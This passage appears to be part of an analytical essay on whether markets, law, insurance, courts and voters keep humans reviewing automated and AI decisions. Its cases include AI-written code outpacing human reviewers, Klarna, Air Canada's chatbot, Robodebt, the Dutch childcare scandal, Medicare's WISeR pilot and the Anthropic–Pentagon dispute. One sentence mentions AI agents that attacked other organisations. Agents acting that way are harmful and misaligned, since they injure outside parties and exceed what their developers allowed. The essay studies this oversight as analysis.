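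The evidence for automation is better in decisions about access. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. The government guaranteed these loans, so the lenders bore no credit risk. After traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. But software that estimates credit risk could widen racial gaps. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, calculated that Black and Hispanic borrowers would be less likely than others to gain from a switch to machine learning.

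These studies fit the distinction between decisions where a refusal loses a customer and those where it saves a payment. A lender that refuses a good borrower loses profit, and automation made small loans cheaper to process, so competition favored fairer lending. The studies also show that requiring a human decision could do harm if the human is more biased than the software. A right to have a person reconsider a refusal carries less of this risk because the applicant decides whether to use it.

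### What the law adds

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A firm may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

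The word "solely" seemed to exempt companies that only supply scores. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, argued that it only calculates scores and that banks make the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A borrower may therefore have rights against SCHUFA even though the bank is SCHUFA's customer. In February 2025, in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated decision.

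The EU's AI Act requires firms that deploy "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties do not depend on anyone complaining first, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

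American rules vary more. In September 2026 California banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire workers. Being free to leave does little to help a worker who is being fired, and her employer may never learn that the software was wrong. But a ban on AI-only decisions can still let a manager approve whatever the software recommends. The Cigna judge rejected that kind of arrangement because of the wording of Cigna's plans, and another court might accept it under a law that is less specific about what the person must do.

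Rights that depend on a complaint also face the problem that keeps *d* low. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured Americans believed they had a legal right to take a refusal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. The AI Act's oversight duties don't depend on such knowledge, but its list of high-risk uses covers the pricing of life and health insurance without naming private insurers' refusals of claims. A European patient whose private insurer used software to refuse her scan might therefore have to invoke Article 22 herself, and would first have to find out that software had made the decision.

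## What human review costs a firm, and what errors cost it

Unlike an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a scan, a software company rarely gains from its errors, because crashes hurt its own customers, who can stop paying. Market pressure to check an AI system's work should therefore be strongest where errors harm a firm's own customers or operations. Whether a firm then keeps human review depends on what the review costs and whether a cheaper method would prevent the same errors.

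### When software writes faster than people can check

Suppose a programmer takes eight hours to write a change to a program, and a colleague takes two hours to check it. If AI cuts the writing to 48 minutes, checking rises from 20% to 71% of the total time. Making the writing instant would then save only another 48 minutes, while dropping the check would save two hours. Faster AI therefore makes review more tempting to cut, even if each check takes as long as before.

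Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one step of a process leaves the slower steps to set the pace. Anthropic says it has run into this limit because human code review has become the bottleneck as its model Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured the effect at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's completed *pull requests* within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reads before it enters the product. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

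By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimated that AI accounted for an increase of nearer 1.5 times. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times but its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

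| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Accepted into the product | 91% | 85% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that a person reviewed more than doubled, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but in other cases the reviewer may have acted like the doctor who signs refusals without opening the files.

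The company's rough measures of quality showed no sudden damage. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call the acceptance rate essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that the company did not accept rose from 9% to 15%. They also warn that these measures miss many defects, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, so quality could have declined undetected.

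A manager who saw these results might conclude that *p* in the earlier formula, the share of decisions in which review corrects an error, is small, because people had examined a smaller share of the code and nothing measurable had gone wrong. The company's target also rewarded accepted changes and gave no credit for checking them. But this is one company, with no limit on its AI spending, and the pressure came from an executive's target, so the study doesn't show whether competitors would have forced the same change.

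The evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Around 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review by another person, and this share held steady from early 2024. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially strong signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

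*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced jointly by people and AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code got these pull requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was reversed for purely human work. But many open-source projects have no paying customers to lose, so they are a weak test of market discipline.

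Companies are delegating larger pieces of work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the percentage doesn't show how closely the supervisors check the work.

In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and the respondents were describing their own employers. The survey drew 1,719 responses in May and June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, and no more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents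 in any one business function. These figures don't show whether the agents make decisions or who reviews them.

Fear of competitors may lead firms to adopt AI before they know what its errors will cost. In *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, Ivanova (2025) reports on an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, in which 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The survey also found that only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return. IBM sells AI services, but the second finding is unlikely to help it sell them. These answers fit the argument that competition pushes people out of decisions, though disappointing projects also give firms a reason to reconsider.

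### Firms that brought people back

Customer service is a useful test because a bad answer reaches the customer directly. In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said its chatbot did the work of 700 human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight and ended up with "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

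This was a smaller reversal than it sounded. Ivanova reports that Klarna's new scheme then had two freelance agents, and a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped the scheme would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced human agents. That plan would change who answered the difficult questions, but would not necessarily increase the number of people answering them.

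Klarna kept automating, and by the third quarter of 2025 it said the chatbot did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said that customers had complained of generic answers and that people eventually leave after poor service. Klarna said satisfaction had not dropped. Its active users grew by 32% in a year to 114 million, so there was no sign of customers leaving in large numbers, although new users could have offset the loss of unhappy ones. Spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million a quarter, but fell by about 10% per active user.

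Siemiatkowski has since described a service with two tiers, in which AI handles basic requests and people provide "VIP" service, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*. Klarna recruits some of its keenest customers to work part-time as customer service agents. Siemiatkowski says everyone who wants a human connection should get one, but he expects the company's workforce of more than 3,000 to fall below 2,000 by 2030. Customers can still reach a person if the VIP tier is open to everyone who asks, but if Klarna reserves it for its most valuable customers, everyone else may have only the chatbot.

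Klarna said it made the change because of service quality. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the pressure came from a trade union. In July 2025, the bank announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a "voice bot" that asks callers what they need and passes them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*.

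The bank claimed the bot had reduced the number of calls. Its staff said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised to the workers. It said its assessment had not accounted for "all relevant business considerations", according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*.

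If the union's account is right, the bank needed these workers whatever its customers thought of the bot. But workers had to contest the bank's claim about call numbers before it admitted the mistake. Customers waiting on the phone could not have known whether the bot had reduced calls, so they could not easily challenge the bank.

The bank continued to automate customer service after the reversal. By May 2026 its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that hundreds of chat workers employed by a contractor in Johannesburg had lost their jobs. The chatbot's resolution rate doesn't measure how many customers got the right answer or how many gave up.

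Nobody has reliable figures on how common such reversals are. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* repeats a claim, attributed to CNBC, that about half of companies that replaced employees with AI had a costly reversal, but it gives no sample or method. It also describes Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores and uses a chatbot to handle about 47% of customer enquiries. Ingka retrained many service workers as interior design advisers instead of dismissing them, but their new jobs did not involve checking the chatbot's answers.

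### Who answers for a chatbot

A firm would have less reason to check what its chatbot tells customers if it could disown the answers. Air Canada tried to disown an answer its chatbot gave Jake Moffatt, who booked flights to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that a passenger who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and applied within the 90 days, and Air Canada refused the claim.

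In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, saying that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

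A commentary on Barry Sookman's blog, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls the decision incremental because earlier law had already dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools. The ruling does not bind other courts. It also may not concern the kind of AI that companies use now, because Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked and the conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT was released. Still, the ruling clearly rejects the idea that a company can treat the software it deploys as a separate party.

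Moffatt received a small award of 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and tribunal fees. The damages were roughly the extra fare that Air Canada had collected because of the error, so in the formula *g* was about $651 and *L* about $812. On those figures alone, even free review would be worth having only if the airline had to pay for more than 80% of such errors. Few customers would save a screenshot, exchange emails for months and then file a claim. But *L* also includes staff time and bad publicity, and the worldwide attention to the case may have cost Air Canada more than the award.

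Air Canada also had a cheaper remedy than human review. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. One correction could protect every later customer who asked the same question, without anyone reading the individual answers. Such liability encourages a firm to repair its software, and it preserves human review only where repairs fail or cost more than review.

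### How insurance could put a price on delegation

Firms usually buy insurance against claims like Moffatt's, so insurers could influence how much firms delegate to AI. In a hypothetical example, an insurer charges a retailer $500,000 a year if its chatbot handles refunds alone, and $300,000 if staff check each refusal. Checking lowers the premium by $200,000, so the retailer keeps the checks if they cost $150,000 a year but drops them if they cost $250,000.

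A liability insurer sees claims from many firms, so it may learn sooner than any single customer could which systems fail. But it bases its premium only on the claims it expects to pay. If wronged customers seldom claim, the premium stays low however much harm delegation does. Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Insurers can reduce it by auditing the firm or making it pay the first part of each loss.

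An *exclusion*, a clause that removes certain losses from an insurance policy, puts the cost of those losses back on the firm. A large retailer then has more reason to check its chatbot. A small retailer that would go bankrupt before paying a large claim may not change its behaviour, and its customers could get no compensation.

Some insurers have moved to exclude AI risks from their cover. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Insurers are cautious partly because a fault in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of firms in the same week, whereas ordinary accidents mostly happen independently.

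In 2025 another company, Armilla, began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also launched that year, links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. Such audits could reveal problems that customers can't see. But the company selling the cover might set a low standard to win business, and passing its audit could then be as easy as getting the badge in the earlier example of careful and careless insurers.

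These insurance products are too new to show whether insured firms keep more people involved in their decisions. The policies' conditions may not require human review. Cover for declining performance might not pay out for a chatbot that has given the same wrong answer since its first assessment, because its performance has not declined. If automated tests reduce claims as much as human reviewers do, a liability insurer has no reason to charge more to a firm that relies on the tests.

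### Reliability without reviewers

Firms can have software pick out doubtful cases and send only those to a person, rather than checking every decision or none. As in the earlier example, suppose a review costs $5 and an uncorrected error costs the firm $300 on average. Suppose also that the software flags 5% of decisions and that these contain 80% of the errors. The table assumes that reviewers correct every error they see.

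| Errors per 1,000 decisions | Value per decision of reviewing everything | Value per decision of reviewing flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +$4.00 | +$6.95 |
| 10 | −$2.00 | +$2.15 |
| 1 | −$4.70 | −$0.01 |

At ten errors per thousand decisions, the firm would stop checking every decision but still have people review the flagged cases. This is the strongest commercial argument for lasting human review, and it resembles the arrangement at Klarna, where people take the harder questions. However, the software selects the cases people see, and it fails to flag a fifth of the errors. At one error per thousand, even selective review would cost more than it saves.

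Real reviewers also miss errors, which lowers *p* further. They may miss them more often when errors are rare, because someone who has approved 999 correct answers may not read the next one closely.

Human review can be worth paying for when errors are rare but very costly. If one decision in 10,000 contains an error that would cost the firm $100,000, and reviewers catch every such error, checking all decisions saves $10 per decision and costs $5. Firms therefore have a reason to keep people checking large payments or safety-critical software. AI developers had a similar reason to pause training after their agents attacked other organisations. But if reviewers catch fewer than half of these errors, review costs more than it saves, and the firm would do better to spend the money on automated tests that catch more.

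Some customers may want to reach a person even when the software is right, and Klarna is betting that enough of them do to justify its human tier. But that tier provides human review only if the agents who hear complaints about a decision can also change it.

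## Governments as users and buyers of AI decisions

A person who disputes a benefits decision can't take her claim to a rival state. The agency's loss from an error, *L* in the earlier formula, must therefore come from courts, voters or bad press. Its gain, *g*, can be large, because money it wrongly withholds or reclaims improves its budget. Companies that supply the software could also restrain a government by refusing to do what it asks.

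Governments automated benefit decisions well before today's AI products existed. Errors in these decisions led to scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, which began long enough ago to show how quickly courts, voters and the press correct such errors.

### Robodebt: debts calculated from an average

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later nicknamed Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. The system needed only simple arithmetic, not AI. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains that the system spread each person's recorded income evenly across the period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

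In an invented example, a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while claiming. The system spreads her earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the system calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights. It bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing.

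She then had to explain the difference. If she couldn't, the government treated the debt as real and could take the money from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010, so some people needed payslips that were years old.

According to a government summary of the royal commission's report on Robodebt, released by the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C), officials seldom used averaging before the scheme, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income was steady. Robodebt dropped these precautions and left recipients to find the errors themselves.

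The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Officials had good reason to expect this. According to the summary released by PM&C, an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from those staff calculated by hand. Lawyers warned the same year that the method might not be consistent with the law. Officials removed the references to averaging from the proposal before it reached the Cabinet, and the commission concluded that one of them set out to mislead ministers.

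*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it for almost three more years. It did so despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging as a basis for debts, according to Beach (2026), the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. Winning at the tribunal could free a person from her own debt, but it did not stop the system from sending the same demand to others.

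The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, under pressure from two lawsuits. In one, brought by Deanna Amato, it agreed to a court order stating that averages were not enough to establish a debt. In the other, a class action, it paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement, on top of refunding what it had collected. The judge who approved the settlement saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

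New evidence uncovered by the royal commission then allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. In June 2026, Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, and the Australian Department of Social Services expects payments to begin before the end of the year (*Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, 2026). The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what the government collected.

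*L* was far larger than *g* on these figures, so a government that foresaw them would have paid for proper checks. But the deployer in the formula is a single decision-maker, and a large penalty does little to encourage review if it falls on somebody else. The ministers who launched Robodebt could claim the expected savings immediately, and taxpayers met most of the cost years later.

### The Dutch childcare allowance

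Dutch parents have received an allowance towards childcare since 2005. If the tax authority found an error, such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parents' own share of the costs, it reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 but failed to pay €200 of her share could owe the full €10,000. Poorer parents received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest debts.

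The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, traces this "all or nothing" rule to a choice by the tax authority. The law did not explicitly require it. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised that the authority could reduce an allowance in proportion to the error, and said the stricter approach was no more than arguable. The authority chose the stricter approach, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld it for years.

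A self-learning model helped decide which applicants to check. It was trained on correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators to pick out suspicious ones. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the data protection authority later found the processing improper and discriminatory.

Staff then checked the selected applications by hand, but they tended to presume that parents were acting in bad faith, and under the rule a parent could lose the whole benefit over a trivial mistake. Objections took a long time, and the authority did not handle them independently of the official who had made the first decision. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a childcare agency under suspicion. They assumed, without evidence, that 80% of these parents were in the wrong.

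The authority also had a financial reason to find errors, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect awards. When politicians designed the system, they rejected a hardship clause, arguing that an agency handling so many payments had to operate like a machine. Much of the harm therefore came from rules that gave staff no more discretion than software would have had, and replacing the risk model with people would not have fixed those rules.

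The Dutch National Ombudsman published a report on 232 affected families in August 2017, but ministers treated the case as isolated until 2019. In October 2019, the Council of State reversed its position and the government decided to end the rule. Parliament then made the government suspend forced collection. In January 2021, the government resigned over the scandal, in which at least 10,000 people had been labelled as fraudsters, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). The government had promised each family at least €30,000.

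The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) presented the findings of a second inquiry, into how the scandal could have happened. When it was published, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). One couple who had testified were still trying to bring their children home from foster care.

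### How well courts, voters and the press worked

The table sets out how long each correction took.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Government lawyers raise doubts or suggest a milder rule | 2014 | 2009 |
| Heavy public criticism or a critical official report | End of 2016 | August 2017 |
| Government drops the rule | November 2019 | October 2019 |
| Compensation | Settlements in 2021 and 2026 | Many parents still waiting in February 2024 |

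Courts did the most to end both schemes, but they took years, and for most of that time the Dutch Council of State made matters worse. Once it had approved the strict rule, officials told ministers that they had no legal alternative. Judges protect people from software that breaks the law, but they may not do so when it correctly applies a harsh one.

Court action also depended on someone being willing to fund it. The Australian class action went ahead because a law firm, Gordon Legal, agreed to charge nothing unless it won. The judge who approved the 2021 settlement doubted that the case could have been brought otherwise. Most of the debts were too small to justify individual lawsuits, so without a class action the share of errors the government paid for (*d*) would probably have stayed low.

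Elections have a weaker record. The Australian coalition that introduced Robodebt won the elections of 2016 and 2019. Labor defeated it in 2022 and within months set up the royal commission, which brought out the facts, but only after the scheme had ended. In the Netherlands, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the most seats two months after his government resigned, and he stayed in office.

This isn't surprising, because 433,000 people are less than 3% of Australian voters, and many of the others wanted the government to be tough on benefit fraud. The royal commission found that such fraud was minuscule and that ministers had given a different impression. Dutch politicians demanded harsher checks in 2013 after the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had used fake addresses to claim benefits. Political pressure helped to create the problem in both countries and later helped to solve it.

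The press exposed both problems but could not stop them quickly. When Australian newspapers reported complaints, ministers attacked the people complaining and insisted that nothing had changed. Dutch ministries gave parliament incomplete, inaccurate or late information, and journalists and members of parliament spent years obtaining the facts. Official watchdogs did little better in Australia. The royal commissioner, quoted in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), found it disheartening that the ombudsman, the information commissioner, the tribunal and the office overseeing government lawyers had not hindered the scheme.

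The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended that the government consider new laws on automated decisions, under which people would have a clear way to seek review and agencies would publish their rules and algorithms for outside experts to examine. It also suggested a body with the power to audit such systems. An auditor could have compared a sample of averaged debts with manual calculations and found the 95% discrepancy without waiting for anyone to complain.

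Both scandals support the view that governments can gain from decisions people cannot easily contest. People on benefits may be especially exposed because the state depends little on their taxes, as Drago's argument implies. But they eventually forced two wealthy democracies to repay them. It is hard to see what would have stopped either scheme in a country without independent courts or a free press.

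### WISeR: paying companies to review treatment

The American government is testing AI in traditional Medicare, the publicly run counterpart of Medicare Advantage. Patients in traditional Medicare have rarely needed permission before treatment, but that changed in six states on 1 January 2026, when a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) began. Six private companies now use AI to help review requests for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators.

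The government has a reasonable case for checking these procedures. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service, so they can profit, at taxpayers' expense, from treatment that patients don't need. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* (2026), citing KFF, reports that average spending on each use of skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024.

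The way the government pays the companies is more troubling. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) cites a finding by Congress's spending watchdog that the companies' pay depends on requests "that did not result in a paid claim". A company can therefore earn a share of the savings when Medicare doesn't pay. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article hostile to the pilot, puts this share at up to 25%. It also reports a warning from the chief actuary's office at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, that companies had an incentive to refuse as many claims as possible.

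CMS built in two main safeguards. A human clinician must review every refusal, and a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. But losing the payment doesn't remove the incentive to refuse care wrongly. Suppose a procedure costs $1,000 and the company keeps 25%, and so earns $250 from a refusal. If patients overturn one wrongful refusal in five, the company still averages $200 on each. CMS would have to charge it an extra $1,000 for every reversal, four times its fee, before wrongful refusals stopped being profitable.

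The clinician could prevent wrongful refusals if she has the time and authority to disagree with the software. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that she will prevent them, because busy clinicians often defer to a computer's recommendation. Her employer also earns more when she agrees with a refusal. Cigna and UnitedHealthcare also promised clinician review in their policies.

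A company that refuses too much could still lose its contract or face other penalties. CMS noticed problems within weeks, and in this respect it acted as a demanding customer. Hanson reports that between January and March it sent letters to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that it questioned. Patients knew nothing about the letters until October, when a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made them public.

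*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), published by the same group, describes an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages that showed widespread delays and refusals and included reports of harm to patients. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) had described similar problems in June. These records cover the first months of a hurried launch, so the problems may ease as the system settles down, but the incentive in the contracts will remain unless CMS changes them.

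HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. Use of steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and use of the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. They found no significant change in services that did not need permission, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the fall. But they couldn't tell whether the treatment patients no longer received was wasteful or necessary.

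Appeals won't settle that question either. Some doctors may stop proposing a procedure because asking for permission takes too long, and their patients then have no refusal to appeal. A patient could leave for a Medicare Advantage plan, but those plans require permission for many more services. A better test would be to have independent doctors examine a random sample of refused requests and check how patients fared after their doctors stopped making such requests.

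### When a supplier refuses: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that buys AI from a private company also depends on that company's terms. The US defence department began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a policy that restricted its use. That September the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". This account comes from Anthropic's own court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that act without human control.

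Anthropic argued that current AI is too unreliable to choose targets alone, and that mass surveillance at home is incompatible with democracy. The Pentagon replied that a contractor should not constrain military action that the law allows. One argument for the Pentagon's position is accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's directors. But existing law may permit forms of surveillance that were impractical before AI and that Congress never considered.

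In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that stops defence contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two laws. OpenAI meanwhile signed a contract with the Pentagon. After a public protest, it amended the contract to add protection against domestic surveillance.

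Anthropic challenged both notices. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one, ruling that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. The law behind that notice concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other notice by two votes to one. The law in that case covers manipulation by "any person", hostile or not. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. It also held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety. The Pentagon had skipped some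 required steps before issuing the notice, but the majority considered this harmless.

The Pentagon can therefore exclude Anthropic from its contracts under one law, while the California judge's order still blocks the broader designation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since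 2018.

### How customers responded, and what the dispute shows

Many consumers took Anthropic's side at first. Claude passed ChatGPT in American downloads, and reports put the rise in ChatGPT uninstalls at either 200% or 295%. The two figures may use different baselines, and neither is a share of ChatGPT's users. Even a large percentage rise can mean a small loss of users. If one user in 1,000 normally uninstalls the app on a given day, a 295% rise brings that to about four in 1,000.

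ChatGPT kept growing despite the protest. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 800 million in October 2025. That total is worldwide, so it could hide a lasting loss among Americans who object to military work, and it doesn't show how many of the users who left came back. But the growth gives OpenAI little commercial reason to regret the contract.

The response still gives the market argument some support. People switched chatbots because of how the government might treat others, which is more than the argument requires, and OpenAI changed its contract after the protest. But their choice was unusually easy because both chatbots were free to try, the dispute was front-page news, and switching took minutes. A patient in Ohio whose doctor's request goes through WISeR can't expect millions of people to boycott the company that reviewed it.

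Competition also weakened the effect of Anthropic's refusal. A government that wants a particular use needs only one capable supplier to agree. If each of five suppliers independently has an 80% chance of refusing, all five will refuse only about a third of the time. A supplier's refusal can delay the government, raise its costs or draw public attention, but it can't reliably prevent the use. This fits the argument that competition removes limits on delegation. However, Anthropic kept its two limits even at the risk of losing government work, which is evidence against the strongest form of that argument.

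The Pentagon's reaction supports the view that powerful institutions will resist limits on their use of AI. It could have just stopped buying Claude and chosen another supplier, but it also tried to stop its contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Even so, the government and a leading AI company opposed each other, as Pisanty expected would sometimes happen, and one court ruled for the company.

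If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, companies that want defence contracts will have more reason to accept any lawful use from the start. Congress could settle the underlying question by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would apply no matter which company won the contract, and the legislators who set them would answer to voters.
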